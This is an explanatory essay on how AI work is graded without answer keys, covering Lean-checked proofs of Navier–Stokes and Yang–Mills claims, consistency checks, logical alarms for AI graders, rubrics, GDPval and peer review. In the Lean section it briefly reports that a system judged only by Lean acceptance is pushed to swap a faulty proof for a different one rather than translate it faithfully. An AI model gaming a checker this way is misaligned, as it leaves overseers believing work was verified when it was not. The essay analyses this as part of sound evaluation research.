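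That date is itself a forecast, and graders can check it only by scoring newer models on enough questions with known results. Those results take weeks to arrive for questions about next month's inflation. Questions about long-term trends take years to resolve, and by then developers will have replaced the models that answered them. A grader who needs an earlier warning can at least check whether a system's forecasts contradict one another.

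## Answers that can be checked by a program or by logic

If two forecasts contradict each other, a grader can tell that at least one is wrong without asking an expert or waiting for the event. In mathematics, a program can show that an answer is correct by checking the entire proof, but in other fields logic can usually show only that there is a mistake somewhere.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A formal proof in Lean contains the definitions, the statement to prove and the steps of the argument. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already accepted. It can check even proofs that are too long for human referees. The grader also doesn't need an answer key, and answer keys in mathematics benchmarks have often been wrong.

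Someone writing a Lean proof can easily cheat by using the keyword "sorry" to leave a step unproved, or by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part. Graders can search for both automatically.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine an AI system that mistakenly writes "prime" instead of "odd" when translating "There are infinitely many odd numbers." Both sentences are true, so Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong one.

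Errors in definitions can be harder to see. In another of their examples, slightly simplified here, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. If 0 counts as a natural number, there is no such n, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. The book then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. That statement is meaningless, since r doesn't exist. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. So in the Lean version, n is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the equation.

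Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can recognise every case of this kind. Even a program that could tell whether any other program will eventually stop, which is already impossible, would fail. But the theorem is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from showing that the definitions in one particular paper make sense, as careful authors already do.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

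The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion under these equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up.

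About 10,000 AI agents worked together on the successful attempt and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. OpenAI published the Lean code and a 166-page paper in ordinary mathematical language.

Mathematicians' confidence in the result comes mainly from the code. On the day of the announcement, Howlett (2026) wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the code had compiled as expected and that the community therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

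The same mathematicians criticized the paper. Gómez-Serrano said that it was "not written for humans" and didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working toward the same result with a colleague at Anthropic, called it "a terribly written paper". James Maynard of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

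A referee normally becomes convinced that a theorem is true by following the argument for it. With Lean, mathematicians can be convinced before they try to understand the argument. This is a great advantage for grading the AI system, because no expert had solved this problem and there was no answer key. But mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that the theorem is true. In Maynard's view, the point of the problem was also to gain the understanding behind the answer.

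Lean has also begun to affect when mathematicians announce results. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, describes researchers using Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow. According to the blog, Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### Did Lean check the written proof?

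On October 6, Bastounis and colleagues argued that the Lean code doesn't verify the written paper, because the two contain different proofs. They distinguish proving a statement from translating a text. People often confuse the two because an AI system can start from the same written proof in both cases.

When the task is to prove a statement, somebody has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the system uses the written proof as a guide. Any proof that Lean accepts is a success. When the task is to translate a text into Lean, every definition, intermediate result and argument has to keep its meaning, so a different proof is a failure even if it is valid.

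A small experiment shows why the difference matters. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They also gave it a faulty proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were never negative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the faulty version gives −1, although p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It worked out the right factors and produced a correct proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the original argument would have concluded that a wrong proof was right.

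A system judged only by whether Lean accepts its work has good reason to repair a faulty proof or find another one, because a faithful translation of the original would fail.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. One concerns a lemma (an intermediate result) that bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives. The function comes from solving an equation that involves another function, F. The paper's lemma requires bounds on only the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean results require bounds on the first m + 5, which makes them weaker. The requirements differ because the two proofs use different infinite sums.

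Lean has therefore not confirmed this lemma as the paper states it. But the main theorem doesn't seem to need the stronger version, since the Lean proof doesn't use it.

The other mismatch is in an estimate of the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that a solution is unique. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how fast the fluid moves. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply the speed changes from place to place, and its proof is substantially different. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare, so the Lean result can't simply replace the one in the paper.

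They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and ask mathematicians to give it the same peer review as any other proof. They suspect there are more mismatches, but finding them is slow because someone has to read both versions closely. They used GPT-6 Astra to help with this and then checked the examples by hand.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This would explain the mismatches, but OpenAI would also be conceding the main point, because Lean would have checked only one of them. In its defence, the company had described the code as a formalisation of "the results presented in" the paper, which needn't mean the same arguments. But the lemma about derivatives is also one of the paper's results, and the Lean version differs.

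According to Hindustan Times, Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The theorem is therefore probably true, and the dispute is over whether the 166 pages correctly explain why. A mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas in other work can't rely on Lean's acceptance of the main theorem, because Lean may have checked a different lemma from the one in the paper.

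AI systems have also had trouble when the task was explicitly to translate a text. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 500,000 lines of accepted code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in it, but he could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. If those systems misread the books in the same way as the translating systems did, their checks would be little evidence that the translations were correct.

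### The Yang–Mills claim

On October 26, OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium Prize Problem, and this time outside experts checked the formal statement before its release. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians had not been able to show that the theory is well defined. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it is well defined, and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved existence. The proof doesn't address the mass gap.

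OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross. On November 3, the committee said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof agreed with the written one. A week later, according to Mint, the committee said it was satisfied and released the formal proof, which is about a million lines long. It continued to withhold the 1,147-page written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

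The committee could reasonably vouch for a theorem without fully understanding its proof. The physicists had to understand the statement and the definitions it depends on to know what the theorem says, but they could rely on Lean to check the steps of the proof.

Their check also found a problem that Lean could not have found. In a further statement on November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean accepts any correct proof, even if the theorem is too weak for its purpose. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it was based on.

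On the same day, after criticism of the secrecy, the committee released the written proof and all the other OpenAI material it held, with each item marked as unassessed. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* says that OpenAI's claims concern quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks) and "completions of the Standard Model", as well as the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory. The committee defended the delay by saying that it had found faults and that readers should learn about them together with the material. But outsiders had to wait a month to compare the public claims with the written proof.

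A critic of the announcement objects that OpenAI hasn't proved the kind of existence that the prize problem asks for. The official description, by Edward Witten and the committee member Arthur Jaffe, excludes existence proofs that rely only on compactness, unless other methods establish further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. Mathematicians try to construct the theory as the limit of simpler approximations. A compactness argument shows that some selection of those approximations approaches a limit, but it may establish little about what the limit is like or whether there is only one. For example, the numbers in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … all lie between 0 and 1, so some selection of them must approach a limit, but that limit can be 0 or 1 depending on the selection. According to the critic, OpenAI's proof relies only on compactness, and OpenAI hasn't separately established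 the mass gap or anything comparable.

OpenAI, however, described its result as part of the prize problem, and Mint reported that in the committee's judgment the model had met the first of the problem's two requirements. Jaffe's presence on the committee gives that judgment some weight. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", although he guessed that a proof of the mass gap was far off. But the official description asks for further properties, so showing that the theory OpenAI constructed is Yang–Mills theory doesn't answer the objection. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the formal theorem with that description, condition by condition.

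Several questions therefore remain open in both cases, even though Lean has accepted the code. The table shows what it would take to answer each one.

| Question | What can settle it | Navier–Stokes | Yang–Mills existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every step of the formal proof follow? | Lean | Yes | Yes |
| Is the formal theorem the one announced? | Experts who read the statement and its definitions | Hansen thinks so | The committee thinks so, after adding its own tests |
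| Is the written proof correct? | Referees, or a faithful translation into Lean | Not settled | Not settled |
| Is this what the prize problem asks? | Comparison with the official description | OpenAI says so | Disputed |
| Do people understand why it is true? | Experts who can explain the argument | Very little, as of September | Not fully, according to the committee |

### Looking for contradictions

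Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean. A chess program's opinion of a position and a forecast of an election don't come with proofs, but a system's answers to related questions can still contradict one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a method for testing systems whose answers nobody can grade directly. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. In their notation, a consistent system f satisfies

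P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If the questions are related in a certain way (P), the answers must be related in a corresponding way (Q). Suppose that before a World Cup, a system gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one of these forecasts must be wrong, though the check can't show which.

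Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). As with AlphaGo's moves, the result of a game seldom shows which ratings were wrong, so the researchers changed positions in ways that should barely affect the rating. For example, if there are no pawns on the board and castling is ruled out, rotating the board should not change the rating.

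| Change that shouldn't matter | Positions | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

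Large contradictions were rare, but they still appeared in 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A beginner who couldn't have found the right move could still see that the two estimates contradicted each other.

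The number of failures also depends on how much the system examines and how the grader picks positions. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many possibilities before rating a position, failures fell to between a third and about a seventh of their earlier number. But they found up to nine times as many failures when they used a program to search for troublesome positions instead of picking positions at random. A low failure rate on random positions may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate on positions that an opponent has chosen to cause trouble.

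They also asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events that were still years away. Each check gave a violation score from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the score was above 0.2. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these figures are now of historical interest.

| Rule | Example | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | Women will, or won't, hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
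| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | The same question about banana exports in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can move in only one direction | The men's 100 m world record can't get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | See below | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues asked the models exactly the same question four times and found that random variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the large violations.

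Bayes' rule says that for any two events A and B,

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

Both sides of the equation P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) are the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance and B a 40% chance. It also gives A a 70% chance if B happens, and B a 40% chance if A happens. The left side is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the model has given two different probabilities for the same event.

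GPT-4 improved on its predecessor much less in this check than in the others. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complicated checks may continue to reveal mistakes as models improve. They may be right, but the checks aren't equally strict. The violation score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a large violation. For the probabilities of an event and its opposite, their sum has to differ from 1 by more than 0.2. Some of the gap between 58.8% and 10.9% may therefore come from how the researchers scored violations.

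Fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't necessarily fix the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together, large violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, although the researchers don't consider the last change significant. If developers train a model to pass particular checks, its success on those checks will be poor evidence that its other answers are consistent.

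Bail decisions are hard to grade because nobody can find out whether a suspect who was refused bail would have committed another crime, and people may also disagree about what would have been fair. But almost everyone agrees that a longer criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and then changed each record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it after the record was made worse.

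The researchers also tested a smaller language model that predicted whether courts would find a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed its prediction. When they reworded the fact the model had weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", but only 7% of its "violation" predictions changed to "no violation". Some of these contradictions could be false alarms, because rewording a fact can subtly change its meaning. The researchers checked the new wording by hand to reduce that risk.

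A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers can all be wrong too. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question about probabilities will pass the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule without knowing anything about the world. A further check could catch this forecaster, since three candidates for one office can't each have a 50% chance of winning. A more sophisticated forecaster could pass that check and still be badly mistaken. Fluri and colleagues also warn that finding no faults doesn't mean there are none.

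### Counting the errors behind a disagreement

Similar reasoning works when several graders answer the same questions. If a program checks an AI grader, someone has to check that program too. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, calls this an endless validation chain, which arises whenever the checking method relies on information other than the graders' answers. He proposes using only logic and those answers to rule out impossible levels of accuracy.

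Suppose two graders each answer yes or no to the same 10 items and differ on 4 of them. Each of the 4 items has a true answer, so exactly one of the graders is wrong about it. Together they have made at least 4 errors. They may also share errors on the 6 items where they agree, and each shared error counts twice because both graders made it. In general,

total errors = items on which they differ + 2 × items on which both are wrong

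In this example, the graders' combined errors can range from 4, if they are right whenever they agree, to 16, if they are wrong whenever they agree. At least one grader must have made 2 or more errors. If the developer requires each grader to be right on at least 9 items, both can pass only if they make no more than 2 errors between them, so at least one has failed. If the developer requires only 8, both can pass with 4 errors between them, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either has failed.

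*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a warning system for AI graders. The user chooses a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether all the graders could meet it, given how often they agreed and disagreed. If no set of true answers would let them all meet it, the program raises an alarm. The user doesn't need an answer key or an estimate of how reliable any grader is.

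This makes the alarm less informative than Dawid and Skene's method, but also less likely to be wrong. In the earlier example with 100 X-rays, their algorithm rated the best radiologist, A, as the worst, because A differed on 26 X-rays from B and C, who shared all their errors. Whenever A and B differ, one of them must be wrong, so they made at least 26 errors between them, and at least one of them made 13 or more. In fact, B made 20. If the hospital required 90% accuracy, the alarm would sound, but it would not show whether A or B was at fault. The hospital would have to re-examine the disputed X-rays to find out.

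With more than two possible answers, the limits are looser, because a disagreement shows only that at least one grader is wrong. If one grader says an animal is a fox and another says it is a wolf, both are wrong if it is a dog.

The alarm can't detect a problem when the graders agree on every answer. If the two graders give the same answers to all 10 items, they must have the same number right, but that number could be anything from 0 to 10. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* acknowledges that logical consistency can't show that graders who agree are correct or that any evaluation is valid. An earlier paper on the same approach, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), likewise claims to prove only that an evaluation is consistent with the graders' answers, not that it is sound.

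This is a serious limitation for AI graders because two copies of the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes. If two graders disagree, a developer who replaces one with a copy of the other removes the warning sign without making either grader more accurate. Detecting errors when graders agree requires some outside knowledge, but a little may be enough. If both graders answer yes to all 10 items and the developer knows that exactly 5 of the true answers are no, each grader has made 5 errors, even if nobody knows which 5.

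## Grading open-ended professional and research work

The lease memo from the first section has no answer key, and no program can check its advice. The client either gets out of the lease or doesn't, but that outcome also depends on the landlord, the court and luck. Graders therefore have to judge how good the memo is, and the format in which they record their judgments determines which of their disagreements remain visible.

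### Three ways to record a judgment

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which an answer earns points. In a side-by-side comparison, the grader sees two pieces of work and picks the better one or declares a tie. In an overall rating, the grader gives the whole piece a single number.

Suppose two partners in a law firm mark the memo about the break clause and the memo about the roof. They agree on each memo's marks out of 10 for legal soundness and clarity, but the first partner thinks soundness should count for 70% and the second thinks clarity should.

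| | Soundness | Clarity | First partner's total | Second partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-clause memo | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Roof memo | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

The partners agree on every individual mark but prefer different memos. If they give only overall ratings, a reader who sees 7.8 and 6.2 for the break-clause memo can't tell whether the second partner has different priorities or is a stricter marker. A side-by-side comparison removes the effect of strictness, but each memo gets one vote, as it would if the partners disagreed about the law. The comparison also doesn't record whether both memos are too poor to send. A rubric fixes the weights beforehand, so both partners arrive at the same totals and the results don't show their disagreement.

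HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, grades answers with rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it consists of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria. Physicians can disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric and about whether an answer meets them. Two physicians using the same rubric may agree closely on whether an answer recommends a blood test, even if one of them would never have asked for the test. Agreement between graders who share a rubric can therefore overstate how far they agree about good advice.

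A rubric's total can also hide a serious failure. An answer to a patient with chest pain might meet nine criteria out of ten but omit the advice to call an ambulance. On HealthBench, leading models doubled their average score within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that their worst-case performance was a third lower and that they remained unreliable in emergencies. Some tests address this by failing any answer that contains certain errors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a legal benchmark called Harvey LAB-AA gives no marks on its main measure to work that gets an important fact wrong, for instance by citing a source that doesn't exist.

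### Comparing AI work with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies on side-by-side comparison. It covers 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and software development, drawn from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product. The published results come from 220 of these tasks, which would take a professional an estimated 9.5 hours on average.

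For each comparison, a grader from the same occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Graders rated the work of the best of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

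That figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a score of 50% would not mean the two sides are equal. If graders call 10% of comparisons a tie and otherwise prefer each side equally often, each side wins 45%, and the model's wins and ties add up to 55%.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, so their ranking depends partly on how much graders care about appearance. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors and other mistakes, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, although the instructions contained no professional knowledge.

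Newer models have replaced all of these. In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up. That gain doesn't show how either model compares with a professional. Results can also differ greatly between tests of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores only 12% on their test, which covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. They left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue elsewhere.

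### What a win rate means when graders disagree

Two human graders of the same work on GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time. This measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Choosing winners by coin toss would score 50%.

To see what this does to a win rate, suppose that there are no ties, that one piece of work is always truly better, and that every grader independently spots it with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

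q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

This gives a q of about 82%. If the model's work is truly better on a share w of the tasks, its expected win rate is

wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)

This is the same formula as for a score against an answer key with independent errors, except that the grader replaces the key. A model that is worse than the professional on every task will still win about 18% of comparisons, and one that is better on every task will win only about 82%. Unreliable graders therefore pull every win rate towards 50%. The effect is small for a model near 50%, but it could hide most of the lead of a model that is far better than the professionals.

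The same agreement figure could also arise if all graders agreed on 42% of the tasks and split evenly on the other 58% because those were matters of taste. Two graders would again agree about 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5), and a model preferred on half of the clear tasks would have a win rate of 50%. But "better" would have no meaning on the matters of taste, so collecting more opinions could not reveal which work was better on those tasks.

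Three graders per item can't distinguish between these two explanations, because about 56% of trios would be unanimous under either one. Ten graders could, because most votes will be close to 8 to 2 if one piece is truly better, but will centre on 5 to 5 if the choice is a matter of taste. Collecting ten opinions on a sample of tasks would be enough. The sample should use work from the strongest models, because graders agreed less about the more capable models and the 70.8% is an average over all of them.

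### Two committees for the same research paper

Research is even harder to grade, because a paper is supposed to contain something new. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, measured how far its reviewers agree by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

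| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 figure of 23.0% slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. However, many papers were close calls. If near misses count as agreement, such as when one committee rejected a paper and the other marked it as barely acceptable, the figure falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

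These results provide a human baseline for AI-written research. In 2021, a committee accepted a paper about 23% of the time. The chance was 49% if the other committee had accepted the paper and 15% if it had not. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good. Stricter standards would not have helped, since Beygelzimer and colleagues found even less agreement about the best papers. If the conference had taken only the papers that one committee chose for special presentation, the other committee would have turned down 89% of them.

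Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement in the reviewers' scores. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

With differences in leniency removed, reviewers' shared judgment of quality and their personal opinions contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27). The scores of two individual reviewers should therefore have a correlation of about 0.50. Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers per committee should cancel some of the personal opinion and raise the correlation between committees to about 0.75, but it was only 0.55. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another, so averaging their scores cancels less personal opinion than averaging three independent scores would.

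Agreement between the committees would not have proved them right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. They therefore compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to find, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. The conclusion is still useful for AI research because it suggests that a very low score is more informative than a high one.

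### Research papers written by AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had people who knew the question unusually well, rather than a conference committee, judge AI research. They found two teams whose papers were finished but not yet public, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, which could not look up the answer. The original authors could then compare the agent's work with what they had learned over months. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data no longer resemble the old.

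The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. But the original authors scored the finished papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They objected to badly chosen data, dense writing and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

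Two papers give very little evidence of how often agents would fail. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to estimate the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and the median estimate was 30%. If that was right, both papers would fail 49% of the time (0.7²). Two human-written papers picked at random from those submitted to the 2021 conference would both have been rejected about 60% of the time.

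The scores are more informative than the rejections alone, since reviewers seem better at recognising poor work. But these reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged a different approach too harshly. They were also co-authors of the study. Several members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias.

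The best evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts. One agent tried several ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and argued that no such method could work, which doesn't follow. A further run of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

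The study therefore shows specific ways these agents failed, but provides almost no information about how often they succeed. It also lacks a human comparison. A human research team could have worked on the same question for the same six days, and the reviewers could have graded both papers without knowing which was which. If the human team's paper had also scored 2, the time limit would be a more likely explanation for the agents' score than their lack of judgment.

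This experiment can't show how accurate the AI reviewers were, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Both papers were poor, and measuring accuracy would require good papers as well. The agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft, but a program that rejects everything would have done equally well. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts.

### Checking an AI grader against experts

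Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI graders. To check an AI grader, researchers have experts grade a sample of the same work and measure how often the AI grader agrees with them. They usually compare this rate with how often the experts agree with one another.

OpenAI's grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between humans. A coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the AI grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the human margin. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably.

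An AI grader can also agree with human graders more often than the 70.8% of the time they agree with each other. If human graders are right 82% of the time, as in the first account above, a perfect AI grader would agree with a single human 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, an AI grader with 65.7% agreement is right about 74% of the time if its errors are independent of the humans' errors. If it has learned their mistakes, such as overrating neat formatting, its accuracy is lower. Where experts disagree this much, comparing an AI grader with individual experts can expose a bad grader, but it can't distinguish a very good one from one that imitates the experts.

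Another approach is to get the experts to agree first. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed senior experts about how they would judge AI answers to questions about the news, then turned their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts applied the standards separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested an AI grader against the settled judgments. The table gives the experts' agreement (0 is chance, 1 is complete) and the AI grader's F1, the measure Elangovan and colleagues also used for chest X-rays. The two columns use different scales.

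| | Two experts with each other | AI grader against the settled answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean of answers that aren't neutral | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results, but the experts agreed partly because the standards simplify the question. Experts can easily agree that a source is a think tank or a newspaper, but it is harder to say whether it was the right source for a particular claim. When experts kept disagreeing, Goldfarb and colleagues revised the standards, which may have made them clearer or removed the difficult part.

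They also had two AI coding programs build graders without expert guidance. On spotting bad sources, the guided grader scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts (again with 0 as chance), compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the others. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that expert reasoning is the critical factor. However, they had refined the guided grader against experts' answers, which gave it an advantage over the other programs, which saw none and had to invent their own definition of a good source. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which developed the method, so an independent test would be valuable. They also acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as truth, and that a different panel might have set different standards.

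### When an AI grader is consistent and wrong

One way to test an AI grader is to use it on tasks that do have an answer key and compare its verdicts with the key. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) did this with 2,160 simulated conversations in which an AI agent served an airline or shop customer. The agent could change the company's records, for example by cancelling a booking, but only if the company's policy allowed it.

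Four methods graded every conversation. The first compared the final records with an answer key. The second was an AI grader that read the conversation, and the third was the same grader with the policy document added. The fourth was a simple rule that checked only whether the agent had changed any records and whether that matched the answer key.

When the AI grader judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. This consistency was no sign of accuracy, since the grader agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that should have failed according to the key.

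To find out which method was right, two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing any method's verdict, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. The table shows how often each method matched their final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

| | Handled the request correctly | Followed the policy | Made the right decision about changing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 82% | 65% | 76% |
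| AI grader | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| AI grader with the policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Simple rule | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Always answering "yes" | 57% | 69% | 56% |

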